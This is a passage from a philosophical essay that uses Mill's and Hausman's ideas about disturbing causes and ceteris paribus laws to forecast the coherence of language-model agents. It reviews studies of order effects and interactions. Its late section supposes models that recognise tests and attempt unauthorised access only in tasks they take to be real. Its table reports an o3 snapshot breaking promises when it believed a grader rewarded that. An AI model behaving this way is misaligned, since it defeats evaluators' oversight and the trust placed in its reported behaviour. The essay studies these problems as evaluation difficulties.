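The right measure also depends on who writes the prompts. GPT-4o's answers about the car and $3,000 look like harmless indifference when averaged over both orders. Suppose it trades the way it answers, picking whichever option comes first at every price from $2,000 to $4,000. A swindler can list $2,000 first and buy the car, then list the car first and sell it back for $4,000. The allowance for the order effect may average out to nothing with honest customers, who list the options in either order, but it is $2,000 a round with the swindler.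 A researcher could measure that loss in advance by varying the price and the order.

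## Whether separate corrections can be added together

An agent at work usually faces several disturbing causes at once, such as the role its operator has assigned it, the order in which the prompt lists the options, and a limit on how long it can think. A forecaster who has measured each effect separately will want to add them up, just as the economist allowed one shilling for the weavers' claim to relief and another for their attachment to home. The sum is right only if each cause has the same effect whatever other causes are present. If a weaver who gives up his claim to relief then needs his family's help more, moving away costs him more than two shillings.

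### Mechanical and chemical combination

Mill took his model of addition from mechanics. If a current carries a boat south at one mile an hour and the crew row south at three, the boat moves south at four. Chemistry is different, because nobody could work out the properties of water by adding those of hydrogen, which burns, to those of oxygen, which feeds a fire. In his autobiography, which Hausman quotes, Mill recalls deciding that a science is deductive if the joint effects of its causes are the sums of their separate effects, and experimental if they are not. An economist can calculate the result of a combination of causes that nobody has observed if economics is deductive, but somebody has to try the combination if it is experimental.

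Hausman gives an example from demand. Suppose people buy 1,000 fewer units of a good for every dollar its price rises, and 200 more for every dollar the price of a substitute rises. If the good's price rises by $5 and the substitute's by $10, the first change lowers demand by 5,000 units and the second raises it by 2,000. Adding these effects gives a net fall of 3,000. But each law holds only while the other price stays the same, so the economist needs a further assumption about how the two effects combine.

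Addition is the wrong rule if each effect is a percentage of whatever demand there is. If one price change cuts demand by 10 percent and the other raises it by 3 percent, demand falls to 0.9 × 1.03 = 92.7 percent of its old level, a drop of 7.3 percent rather than 7. The difference is trivial here, but with a fall of 50 percent and a rise of 50 percent, adding gives no change, while multiplying gives a 25 percent drop. Hausman therefore relaxes Mill's definition so that causes combine mechanically if the joint effect follows from the separate effects by some mathematical rule, not necessarily addition.

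### A test with four conditions

Suppose a researcher asks a model sets of three questions and measures the share of sets in which its preferences don't form a circle. With the options in a fixed order and no assigned role, the model scores 95 percent. Shuffling the options alone lowers the score to 85, and assigning a role alone, such as a cautious investment adviser, lowers it to 90. The researcher can't predict the combined effect from these three scores, so she has to run a fourth condition with both changes. If the model then scores 80, the combined drop is 15 points, the sum of the separate drops. If it scores 55, the combined drop is 40 points, which is 25 more than the sum.

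Statisticians call this test of every combination of factors a factorial experiment, and the extra 25 points an interaction. The interaction is harder to measure than either separate effect because it depends on four scores, each with its own sampling error. With 1,000 independent sets of questions per condition and scores near 80 percent, the margin of error is about 2.5 points on each score and about 5 points on the interaction. An interaction of 25 points would be obvious, but one of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

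Measuring a persona's effect also requires a control. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), adding any of the tested personas to the prompt reversed the model's choice in one type of situation. But the experiment had no condition with meaningless text of the same length, so the reversal could be due to the persona or to the longer prompt.

Whether two effects add also depends on the scale. At 95 percent, the odds of a consistent set are 19 to 1. Shuffling lowers them to 5.7 to 1, dividing them by about 3.4, and the role lowers them to 9 to 1, dividing them by about 2.1. If each cause always divides the odds by the same factor, the two together lower them to 2.7 to 1, or a score of 73 percent. A joint drop of 22 points would then be an interaction in percentage points but not in odds, while a drop of 40 points would be an interaction on both scales. A forecaster who chooses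 the scale after seeing the fourth score can make some interactions disappear, so she should choose it beforehand. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) gives some reason to choose odds. It found that the effects of many small cues in a prompt come close to adding on the logarithm of the odds, with the sum typically explaining about three quarters of the variation between prompts.

### Experiments that changed several things at once

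Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, ran a four-condition test on four models. They rewrote test questions in the English of non-native speakers with eight different first languages, added typing errors, or did both. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, non-native English cost ChatGPT-5.2 an average of 15.3 points of accuracy and the heaviest typing errors cost it 4.9. Both together cost 19.7, almost exactly the sum. (The paper's text reports a much larger interaction for this model, but its table of accuracies doesn't support it.)

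For a small Llama 3 model, the two problems lowered the score by 20.6 and 19.1 points separately, but by only 26.9 points together. Adding the separate effects predicts a score of about 30 percent, whether they are measured in points or in odds, but the model scored 42 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that once one problem has stopped a model from finding the answer, the other can do less further damage.

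A forecaster can't treat the sum as an upper limit on the damage, because not every interaction is like that. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations, the combination lowered ChatGPT-5.2's performance by more than the sum of the separate losses. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it lowered the same model's performance by less than the sum, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by more. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the size or even the direction of an interaction will carry over to another task or model.

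An interaction can also reverse an effect. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) varied the language of the prompt and the language of the answer independently. When the prompt was in English, answers in Norwegian were about 224 words shorter than answers in English. The paper's fitted model implies that when the prompt was in Norwegian, answers in Norwegian were about 76 words longer than answers in English.

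Order effects can depend heavily on content. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) varied the profession in a scenario and whether the man or the woman came first. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the effect size was 0.116 for order alone and 0.285 for the interaction between order and profession. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but human participants in an earlier study showed neither effect. An allowance for order measured with one profession could therefore be badly wrong for another.

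Other interactions are small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) repeated its measurements with the options in the opening question reversed. Only 5 of 60 comparisons showed a detectable change in the effect under study, and none was larger than 8.5 points. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three of the 60 would show up by chance.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made pairs of changes to MMLU questions, such as adding typing errors and splitting words, and tested Qwen3-8B on the altered questions. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than single changes did. The drop also depended on which change came first, which can't happen if each change lowers accuracy by a fixed amount and those amounts add. Order may matter partly because misspelling a word and then splitting it can produce a different prompt from splitting it and then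 misspelling one of the halves.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, points out that a larger loss under two changes together than under either alone isn't enough to show that the changes interact. Suppose a robot that normally always succeeds does so only 60 percent of the time under each change. If the failures are independent, it will succeed 36 percent of the time under both. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), another study of robots, notes that when scores are already near zero, there is little room for further failures, so a small measured interaction is weak evidence that the changes don't interact.

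These experiments mostly measured accuracy or style. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, came closer to measuring coherence by offering 20 models choices between gambles. They varied the order of the two gambles, whether they presented them as gains or losses, whether the model saw the odds or a list of past payoffs, and whether it had to explain its choice. Leading models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made almost the same choices in either order, but order strongly affected the choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1.

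The result for reasoning models is stronger than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured the size of the order effect in each combination of the other factors and then averaged the sizes, so effects in opposite directions could not cancel out. A low average therefore means that order made little difference in most combinations and can have interacted only slightly with the other factors they varied. They are more cautious about interactions in general, warning that joint effects may not add, that averages over several factors can mislead, and that measuring interactions reliably would take many more problems than their three basic pairs of gambles.

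Their comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. If so, forecasters can't simply add the allowances for training and for option order, because the size of the order effect depends largely on the training. A forecaster who measured that effect in a conversational model and subtracted it from a forecast for a reasoning model would overcorrect, because the reasoning model would show hardly any order effect.

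### Restoring what the theory left out

Philosophers of science have argued about the more general question of whether scientists can get from a simplified model back to reality by restoring the omitted causes one at a time. Leszek Nowak thought they could. According to Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019), he held that scientists remove the false assumptions step by step and usually finish by treating the joint influence of those that remain as an error below some threshold. Ernan McMullin also wanted scientists to add the complications back gradually. His example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later included relativity, and the improved model predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed.

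Knuuttila and Morgan think reversing a simplification is rarely so easy. The omitted causes may depend on one another, and several that are negligible separately may matter together. Other assumptions are needed for the rest of the model to work. The economist Frank Knight gave his "economic man" perfect knowledge and foresight, and later described the result as a slot machine with no intelligence. An economist who made economic man ignorant of the future would also have to explain how he reasons, which is much more work than changing one assumption. Completeness seems to play a similar part in the coherence theorems. If we drop it, no single utility function fits the agent's preferences any more, so we can't just add a correction to the old one.

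Rice (2019) goes further in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, arguing that we can correct a model part by part only if we can separate its true parts from its false ones, and that in many of the best scientific models we can't. One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. The theory behind it assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another at a distance and have statistically independent velocities. Physicists need these assumptions to apply the mathematics at all, so Rice sees no accurate part that would remain without them.

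Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use the same law to show how scientists can justify a simplified model. Johannes van der Waals corrected it for the space that molecules occupy and the attraction between them:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

Here b reflects the volume of the molecules and a the strength of their attraction. For one mole of nitrogen at room temperature in a quarter of a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure of about 99 bar. The volume of the molecules raises this by about 18 bar and their attraction lowers it by about 22, which leaves 95. In 25 litres, the two corrections together change the pressure by less than 0.1 percent, so the ideal law is safe to use there.

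Van der Waals's equation is false too, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. Luo and Chua reply that a simple model has some justification if it comes close to a more realistic model in the respects that matter for the purpose, even if it doesn't match a complete description of the world. For the ideal gas, this is a good answer to Rice, because physicists can use the corrected equation to work out when the simple one will fail and by how much. But Luo and Chua accept that some models have assumptions too interdependent to correct one by one.

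A forecast about a language model is probably in that position, since nobody has an equation for the model's choices with a separate term for option order. Luo and Chua's weakest check still applies, in which scientists compare their model's predictions with measurements as they refine it and use the remaining gap to judge how far to trust it. Suppose a forecast based on coherence alone misses an agent's scores by an average of 12 points over many prompts. An allowance for option order reduces the error to 5 points, but adding one for the agent's role raises it to 9. The forecaster should keep the allowance for order and either drop the one for role or check whether it interacts with order.

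### Keeping to tested combinations

Hausman says that when causes don't combine by a known rule, economists can still use the separate law for each cause, but more provisionally and within a narrower scope. For trained agents, a forecaster may have to limit her predictions to combinations that somebody has tested. This matters little to a hospital that plans to run one agent in one role with one set of tools, because it can test that arrangement with the options in both orders. The limit is serious for anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave wherever people use it. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five features that can each be present or absent, but twenty such features would give more than a million combinations.

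A researcher could instead test only the 190 possible pairs of those 20 features and assume that nothing new happens when three or more occur together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that interactions between a few parts of the input stayed fairly stable when the prompt template changed, while those involving many parts were the least stable. So results for pairs may carry over to new wording, but testing only pairs leaves out the interactions that are hardest to predict.

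Even a tested combination may not hold when the instructions are worded differently. *AfriSyCo* (2026) repeated a four-condition test in three wordings, and its statistical margins cover only those three. That caution is sensible because in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), one of Claude's interaction effects was detectable in only four of six analyses that used different instructions or answer scales. A developer who replaces an agent's model would also need to repeat the tests, because ChatGPT and DeepSeek differed on the same instructions.

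## Whether the corrections can be stated before the test

The claim that capable AI agents are coherent seems to be either false or empty. If it allows no exceptions, it is false, because some models' preferences go in circles, as GPT-OSS 20B's did in the runaway-car dilemmas. If defenders add a ceteris paribus clause, "other things being equal", the claim may exclude nothing, since they can explain any failure by saying that other things were not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes the same dilemma for the economic law that prices fall when supply rises. Prices sometimes don't fall, and adding "unless something interferes" makes the law nearly empty.

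### Earman and Roberts's objection

Some of these clauses are harmless. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends, has encased it in something rigid, and so on. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) point out that physicists can replace this list with one condition, that no outside stress acts on the bar's surface. They call the clause lazy, because physicists could spell it out but don't bother. A researcher who says that a model's choices are transitive, other things being equal, may also be using a lazy clause. If she means that the wording, the order of the options and the temperature setting stay the same, anyone can check whether they did.

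The difficulty arises when nobody can complete the list. Take the claim that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs. Knowing that something is an F doesn't tell us that it is a G, or even how likely it is to be one, because we don't know how often other things are equal. We could assume that nothing is interfering in this case. If we can check that assumption, we should write it into the law and drop the clause. If we can't, our prediction depends on something untestable. Earman and colleagues conclude that a law with an open-ended clause is never really tested.

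Statistics don't solve the problem with such a law. A finding that 95 percent of a model's choices are transitive supports a precise claim about that model and those questions. Earman and colleagues ask what it would add to say that the model is also coherent, other things being equal. They suggest treating such sentences as shorthand. An oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, is summarising many exact findings, such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and the effects of tobacco compounds on cells in a laboratory. "Agents are coherent, other things being equal" could likewise be shorthand for a list of measured results and known exceptions, in which case a forecaster would do better to work from the list.

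Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, also say that a useful generalisation with exceptions would be approximately true in most of the cases to which scientists mean to apply it, and that nobody could produce violations systematically with the science's own techniques. Coherence claims about many language models fail the second requirement when the options are close in value, because a researcher can reverse the model's choice by swapping the order of the options. The claims do much better when restricted to options that are far apart in value.

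### Four replies

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey allow a ceteris paribus clause whose exceptions are not listed in advance, but they require some independent factor to explain each exception. They compare the clause to a cheque, which is good only if those explanations exist. Suppose a researcher blames option order for a model's inconsistent answer. She can meet the requirement by showing that the model also favours options in the same position when it answers unrelated questions.

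Earman and Roberts show that explaining each exception independently isn't enough to defend a law. Their example is the "law" that all spheres conduct electricity, other things being equal. A wooden ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains facts about how it responds to heat. Every exception has an independent explanation, yet being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. One could use the same argument to defend the claim that agents with short names are coherent, since every lapse by such an agent has some cause in its prompt or training. Someone who claims that capable agents are coherent therefore also has to show that capability makes a difference to coherence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent, which is some evidence that it does, though larger models may also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

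Pietroski and Rey also require an explanation only after an exception has occurred. Their rule can show that an excuse is bad, but it doesn't give the forecaster a correction to make beforehand.

Marc Lange thinks that scientists in a field share an understanding of which interferences count, even though they can't list them all. He contrasts them with someone who says she can run a four-minute mile and adds an exception after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". Economists don't mention that a comet could destroy life on earth before a larger supply lowers the price, because comets arrive too rarely to matter to them. Biologists don't count crowded chicken farms against their law relating the size of an island to the animals that live on it, because they aren't trying to explain farms.

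Earman and Roberts worry that a whole scientific community could quietly change its mind about what counts as an interference as the data come in, as some critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing. To rule this out, they want scientists to be able to state the content of a law "in advance of testing". The worry is more serious for research on AI agents than for island biology, because AI researchers hardly share an understanding yet of what counts as an interference. When a model always picks the first option, Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifferent, while a follower of Thornley might say that it can't rank the options, so they would excuse different failures.

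Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, defends the clause "other things being equal" by tying it to a mechanism. For example, printing money causes inflation, other things being equal, but not if people hide the new notes in their mattresses. On his account, the clause limits the claim to cases in which the mechanism that economists have in mind runs unimpeded. A condition the mechanism needs may be missing, something outside may interfere with it, or another process may undo its effect. The claim can be true or false even if economists can't list these cases, just as a chemist can make claims about gold without being able to tell, for every specimen, whether it is gold.

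This is a good answer to the charge that the clause is meaningless, but it doesn't help much with testing, since Strevens accepts that scientists may not recognise when their own claim applies. It also requires defenders of coherence to say which mechanism they mean. Katja Grace described several, and different things impede them. For example, an agent that can't examine its own preferences won't reform them, but it may still lose business to more coherent competitors. If a defender has no particular mechanism in mind, the clause has nothing to refer to.

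James Woodward would take the exceptions out of the law and state separately where it holds. He asks whether a relationship still holds when somebody intervenes to change one of its quantities, and over what range of changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observes that microeconomists often require the principles of rational choice to hold when prices or people's information change, but accept that a drug or brain surgery could make a selfish trader generous. Similarly, a researcher could find that a model's choices follow its values when she changes the prices by up to half, but not when she rewords the question.

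Woodward's reply is the most useful of the four to forecasters, because they can measure that range and publish it. Fixing the range before the test also addresses Hausman's worry that people will shrink it after each failure.

### Hausman's four conditions

A forecaster still needs to decide when to trust a claim with known exceptions. Hausman sets four conditions in *Mill's Deductive Method and the Assessment of Economic Hypotheses* (2023): the claim must be lawlike, reliable, refinable and excusable. He presents his account as an interpretation of Mill. De Marchi disputes an earlier version of it in *Mill's Unrevised Philosophy of Economics*, arguing that nothing in Mill's writings or their context shows that he abandoned his 1836 view.

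A lawlike claim supports predictions about new cases, whereas a coincidence such as "all the fruit in my basket is red" gives no reason to expect the next fruit added to be red. The coherence theorems hold whether or not any agent satisfies their axioms, so a law here would have to be about what makes agents satisfy them. Yamin and colleagues have a good candidate, since they trained six models on the expected-utility rule and the models' errors fell. The claim that advanced agents are coherent is less secure, because weaker and stronger models usually differ in many ways at once.

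A claim is reliable only if it is right in nearly all the cases it covers, after allowing for known interferences. With results averaged over both orders, Buchanan and Foster's models met this standard for one-sided choices, in which one portfolio has a higher return and less risk. Even the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested fell well short of it on open questions.

A claim is refinable if adding specific qualifications makes it more accurate or makes it accurate in more cases. Averaging looks like a successful refinement in Wasson and colleagues' tests of moral choices, because a single ranking fitted the averages more often than the individual sets of answers. But the refined claim may still be wrong about a model's answer to a particular prompt.

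Excusability concerns the failures that remain. To blame a failure on an interference, a researcher needs good reason to think that the interference was present and could have caused the failure. Option order meets this condition, because she can read the order off the prompt, swap the options and see whether the answer changes. The amount of computation required also meets it, if she has measured this on other tasks. "The model was not advanced enough" doesn't meet it, unless somebody set the threshold for "advanced enough" before seeing the choice.

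The claim about one-sided portfolio choices does well on all four conditions, but the general claim about advanced agents does not yet meet the second or the fourth, even if we grant that it meets the first.

### Which premise to blame

A forecast about a real agent depends on more than the agent's coherence. It may also assume that the agent read the odds correctly, cares about money and remembers its earlier trades, that its operator has not changed the instructions, and that no other agent is influencing it. When the forecast fails, at least one of these premises is wrong. Hausman's weak-link principle is to blame the most doubtful one, other things being equal.

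A failed forecast is weak evidence against coherence if the forecaster is also unsure of her other assumptions. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in coherence and 80 percent confident in each of the five other assumptions, and that all six are independent. The probability that the other five are all right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the forecast can succeed only when all six are right, its failure should reduce her confidence in coherence from 90 percent to about 86 percent. If she had been 99 percent confident in each of the other five, the same failure should have reduced it to about 31 percent.

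Hausman uses this principle to defend economists against the charge of dogmatism. He rejects Mill's method as stated, because it seems never to let a failed forecast count against the basic laws. But economists working from market statistics have to assume so many doubtful things that they can often keep their laws after a failure without being unreasonable. They lose this excuse when they have better evidence. For example, economists once inferred from theory that a higher minimum wage would put unskilled people out of work, but later found in natural experiments that small increases had little effect.

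Researchers who study language models are closer to the second situation. They can check separately that a model reads the odds correctly, restore its memory before each trade, and keep other agents out. Each step makes one of the assumptions more likely to hold, so researchers can learn more about coherence from a failure.

They also have less reason to start with 90 percent confidence. Hausman's economists had introspection and everyday experience to support some of their laws before any market test. Nobody has comparable experience of being a language model. A forecaster who begins with 50 percent confidence in coherence and 99 percent in each of the other five assumptions should have less than 5 percent confidence in coherence after the failure, which makes it the assumption most likely to be false.

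### When to qualify a theory and when to replace it

The French economist Maurice Allais produced a failure of expected utility theory that was hard to blame on poor data. In the early 1950s he described an urn that contains 100 balls, from which somebody draws one. The chooser first picks between A and B, then separately between C and D:

| Option | Red (1 ball) | White (89 balls) | Blue (10 balls) |
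|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
| C | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

Many people choose A and D. They see little reason to risk a certain million, but in the second problem they will probably get nothing anyway, so they try for the five million. Even Leonard Savage was at first inclined to choose this way.

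No utility function fits both choices. The white balls pay the same in A and B, so they cancel out, and preferring A to B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0). They also cancel out of C and D, which leaves the same comparison, but preferring D to C means that the inequality goes the other way. People who make both choices violate the independence axiom, which requires them to ignore the white balls.

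A defender can qualify the theory by treating the attraction of a guaranteed fortune as a disturbing cause. The qualification is more than an excuse if that cause has effects elsewhere, because the defender must then expect the same pattern whenever one option guarantees a fortune. Hausman thinks whether to qualify or replace a theory is partly a practical decision. Qualifying it makes sense if the exceptions seldom matter where people use the theory and nobody expects a much better one. Replacing it makes more sense if the exceptions often matter and a rival theory accounts for both them and what the old theory covered.

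The philosopher Isaac Levi chose replacement and gave up the completeness axiom. He thinks people often have no exact utilities, so they should rule out only the options that are worse under every utility function they regard as reasonable. They can then choose among the rest on other grounds, such as security.

If $0 has a utility of 0 and $5 million a utility of 1, A has a higher expected utility than B only if the utility of $1 million is above 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91. Someone who can say only that it is between 0.85 and 0.95 can't rule out A or B. The threshold for C and D is the same, so she can't rule out either of those. Security then favours A, which guarantees $1 million. Levi argues that it also favours D over C, though this is less obvious because D is slightly more likely to pay nothing.

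Levi's theory includes expected utility theory as the special case in which people have exact utilities and probabilities. He thinks that case is exceptional, which is a reason to call his theory a replacement rather than a supplement. Few economists followed him, and psychologists had more success with a different replacement.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease threatening 600 lives. About three quarters preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programmes to another group by the number of deaths, about three quarters preferred the gamble. People seemed to weigh losses relative to a starting point more heavily than gains. Kahneman and his co-authors concluded that economists should replace a stable order of preference with one that depends on that starting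 point. They thought the change was manageable because the deviations were systematic.

The same question arises for trained agents when they can't rank their options. Suppose a model takes whichever option comes first when two are close in value. If only 2 percent of its work involves choices that close, a forecaster can keep one utility function and add a warning about close choices. But if its job is choosing between similar flats for tenants, most of its choices may be that close, and the forecaster should then follow Levi and replace the single function with a set of utility functions.

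Economists have another reason to keep expected utility theory: they can teach it. Hausman cites evidence that students who learn economics come to follow the theory more closely. Developers can similarly train a model on the expected-utility rule, but this is a reason to expect coherence only from models trained this way.

### Allowances for a language-model agent

The table lists the main allowances for a language-model agent. The first five have a measured size, the next four have only a known direction, and researchers found the last three only by testing.

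| Cause | Direction | Size | Conditions | Known before the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two equal options | Towards the position the model favours | Worth about 12 points of return to the larger Qwen 3 | Identical portfolios | Only for a model already tested |
| A useless third option | Can favour either of the other two | About 2 points of return for Gemma 4, and 4 for the smaller Llama 3.1 | Choices between portfolios | Only for a model already tested, and only as a band |
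| A decision in an unfamiliar form | More choices that contradict the model's own probabilities | Wrong in 16 to 43 percent of decisions | Small models trained on the expected-utility rule, without written reasoning | Direction yes, size no |
| Belief about what the grader rewards | Towards what the grader rewards | 78 percentage points in how often a late o3 snapshot broke a promise | No safety training | Direction yes, size no |
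| One budget for several problems | Fewer problems solved | 1.38 out of six, when the best division would give 3.12 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming, tight budget | Upper limit yes, shortfall no |
| A habit that goes with right answers in training | More common | Depends on the training run | The habit must already appear in some attempts | Direction yes, if someone knows how often the habit pays |
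| A long task | Results vary more from run to run, relative to their average error | No general figure | Longer reasoning or more actions | Direction yes |
| A specialist role | Less consistent purchases | No general figure | The prompt assigns the role | Direction yes, since Wen's tests |
| A flaw that others seldom exploit | The agent keeps it | Depends on the loss and the cost of a check | Checking costs more than it saves | Direction yes, if someone has measured both costs |
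| Order of two moral stories | Differs between models and questions | Moved physical harm from worst to second least bad for Grok | Moral comparisons | No |
| Examples imitated before reinforcement learning | Differs with the examples | Tool use on 75, 21 or 5 percent of problems | Same reward and similar final scores | No |
| Options the agent can't rank | None, because the choice stays open | The width of the gap, which nobody has measured | Depends on the pair of options and the agent's memory | Only that such gaps are possible |

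The portfolio figures are estimates from Buchanan and Foster's averages, and all the sizes belong to particular models and tasks.

Some measured sizes therefore could not have been stated beforehand. Researchers could use the late o3 snapshot's figure to predict a second test of the same snapshot, but it would be only a rough guess for a different model. Ricardo, by contrast, calculated his limit of 6 or 7 per cent without looking at any prices. The closest equivalent in the table is Wang and colleagues' upper limit for a shared budget, and even that came partly from hindsight.

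For a model that nobody has tested, a forecaster can state the direction of perhaps half of these allowances and the size of almost none. If the model has been tested many times in the same role with the same tools, she can state most of them, although two allowances that are each correct alone may be wrong when combined.

### What to write down

A forecaster can register a prediction by depositing a dated copy where nobody can alter it. Suppose she has estimated Gemma 4's dislike of risk from one set of choices and wants to predict 400 new ones. Each new choice is between two good portfolios and a third that is worse than both. She allows 2 points of return for the third portfolio's influence on the model's choice, and the two good portfolios differ by more than that in 240 of the 400 choices. She predicts that the model will take the more valuable of the two good portfolios in at least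 228 of those 240 choices, or 95 percent.

The registered document would give the exact version of the model, its temperature setting, its instructions and the full text of every question, including the order of the options. It would also give the formula for a portfolio's value, with the numbers filled in so that the researcher can't later choose an attitude to risk that suits her results. It would state the cause, direction, size and conditions of each allowance, and the rule for combining allowances. If she expects option order and the useless third portfolio to matter together, she has to say whether she is adding their effects in percentage points or in odds.

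She would also state that she is making no prediction for the other 160 choices. With an allowance of 10 points, she might have had only 30 choices left to predict, all of them easy, so even a high success rate would have meant very little.

The document should state in advance how she will treat a failure. She could ask the model to repeat the return and risk of each portfolio, and declare the test void if it gets more than 2 percent of them wrong. This rule prevents her from blaming misreading only when the result disappoints her. She also needs a rival forecast that doesn't use a utility function, such as assuming that the model will repeat its choice from the most similar earlier question. If the rival forecast is right 235 times and hers is right 230 times, she has passed her own test but has not shown that coherence helps to predict this model.

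Now suppose she is right only 205 times, and most of the 35 mistakes involve returns written in words instead of digits. She may well have found a new disturbing cause, but her prediction has still failed, and the new cause belongs with the allowances found only afterwards. To move it out of that group, she has to write 200 new choices in both words and digits and predict, before running them, which way the answers will differ and by how much.

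## Predicting agents that cannot yet be tested, with power-seeking as the example

A researcher studying Gemma 4 can rewrite her 400 questions and run them again because the model already exists. Economists rarely had that chance, which was Mill's main reason for relying on deduction. A chemist can try new combinations whenever he likes, but, as Mill wrote, nobody can try out forms of government "on a diminutive scale in our laboratories". To find out by experiment whether trade restrictions make a country poorer, an economist would need two nations alike in everything except their restrictions, and Mill doubted that such a pair would ever exist.

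With language models, researchers can make such a pair in seconds, so running an existing model is usually the best way to find out what it will do. But Mill's reason still holds for more capable systems that nobody has built yet.

It also partly holds for existing models that can recognise a test. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports a lecture on this problem by Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Christiano said that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

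Suppose a model tries to gain unauthorised access in 10 percent of the tasks it takes to be real, and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60 percent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 4 percent. If the next version recognises 90 percent of tests and makes such attempts in 20 percent of the tasks it takes to be real, the measured rate will fall to 2 percent even though the rate in real work has doubled. Tests could also overstate the problem, if a model takes a test to be a game and breaks rules it would follow in real work.

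Mill had a partial remedy. Although economists couldn't experiment on whole nations, he thought they could study the causes one at a time, by observing what individual people want and how they act on it, and then deduce their combined effect. Researchers can likewise measure separate causes in today's models and reason from them to a later system, but this works only if the causes operate the same way in that system.

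### James Mill on absolute rulers

In his 1836 essay, Mill illustrated deduction with the question of whether absolute kings will govern well. He wrote that a theorist would infer from human nature that absolute kings will misuse their power, and would be just as sure if no such king had ever lived. Mill's father, James, had already published a deduction of this kind in an essay on government.

James Mill argued that governments exist because people take what they want from anyone weaker. He reasoned that becoming king doesn't change a man's nature, so a king will take whatever he pleases. A king will also want everyone to obey him exactly, and terror is the best way to achieve that. Mill concluded that unchecked rulers will leave their subjects with barely enough to live on and keep them in the most intense terror. He knew that the Danes had an absolute king and were as well governed as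 any people in Europe. He took the mixed historical record as a reason to deduce how unchecked rulers behave instead of looking to history for the answer.

The historian Thomas Macaulay attacked James Mill's essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829, in an article that opens the second volume of his *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. He asked whether even one of the hundreds of absolute princes who had reigned in Europe during the previous two centuries fitted the description. He then used James Mill's own writings to deduce the opposite, that no ruler will ever do anything that hurts the people. He argued that rulers avoid what gives them pain, that James Mill had counted the bad opinion of others among the worst pains, and that people think badly of whatever hurts them.

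Macaulay did not believe this conclusion, but used it to show that anyone can prove almost anything about politics by reasoning from half of human nature as if it were the whole. One could argue in the same way that a trained AI model will never harm anyone, because developers train models to win people's approval and people disapprove of being harmed. This argument is at least as good as James Mill's, but it is still unreliable.

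Macaulay objected mainly to James Mill's premise that people act from self-interest. If this means only that people do what they prefer, it is true but predicts nothing, because we learn what people prefer by watching what they do. If it means that they care only about wealth and power, it would support Mill's conclusions, but it is false. Mill had shifted from the first meaning to the second. Someone who says that an AI system maximises a utility function, and then assumes that the function rewards control over people, makes the same mistake.

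Macaulay also thought that James Mill had treated power as a single measurable quantity. James Mill had argued that a king and an aristocracy can't share power, because the stronger will take from the weaker until it has everything. Macaulay replied that strength depends on the task. His example was that France would be stronger than England in a war on the Danube but weaker in an expedition to Rio de Janeiro.

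John Stuart Mill came to think that both his father, James Mill, and Macaulay were wrong. In his autobiography, quoted in Liberty Matters' *Two James Mill Myths, Part II* (2014), he complained that his father had treated Macaulay's argument as an attack on reason, when he should have replied that he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing science. According to the same article, the son's account helped to spread a myth about his father. Macaulay wanted to build political theory from history and observation, but the younger Mill thought Macaulay's idea of scientific reasoning would have excluded Newton and Laplace, according to the commentary *Mill's System of Logic*.

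In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill calls the method of his father James Mill's school "geometrical" because it treated each political effect as having one cause. Geometry has no equivalent of two forces that act on a body and leave it at rest, as can happen in mechanics. Mill restated the school's premise as generously as he could, to say that most rulers in a long succession mostly follow their own interests. He still thought it left out too much, because rulers also absorb the feelings of their community and class and follow the maxims of earlier rulers, sometimes against their own interests.

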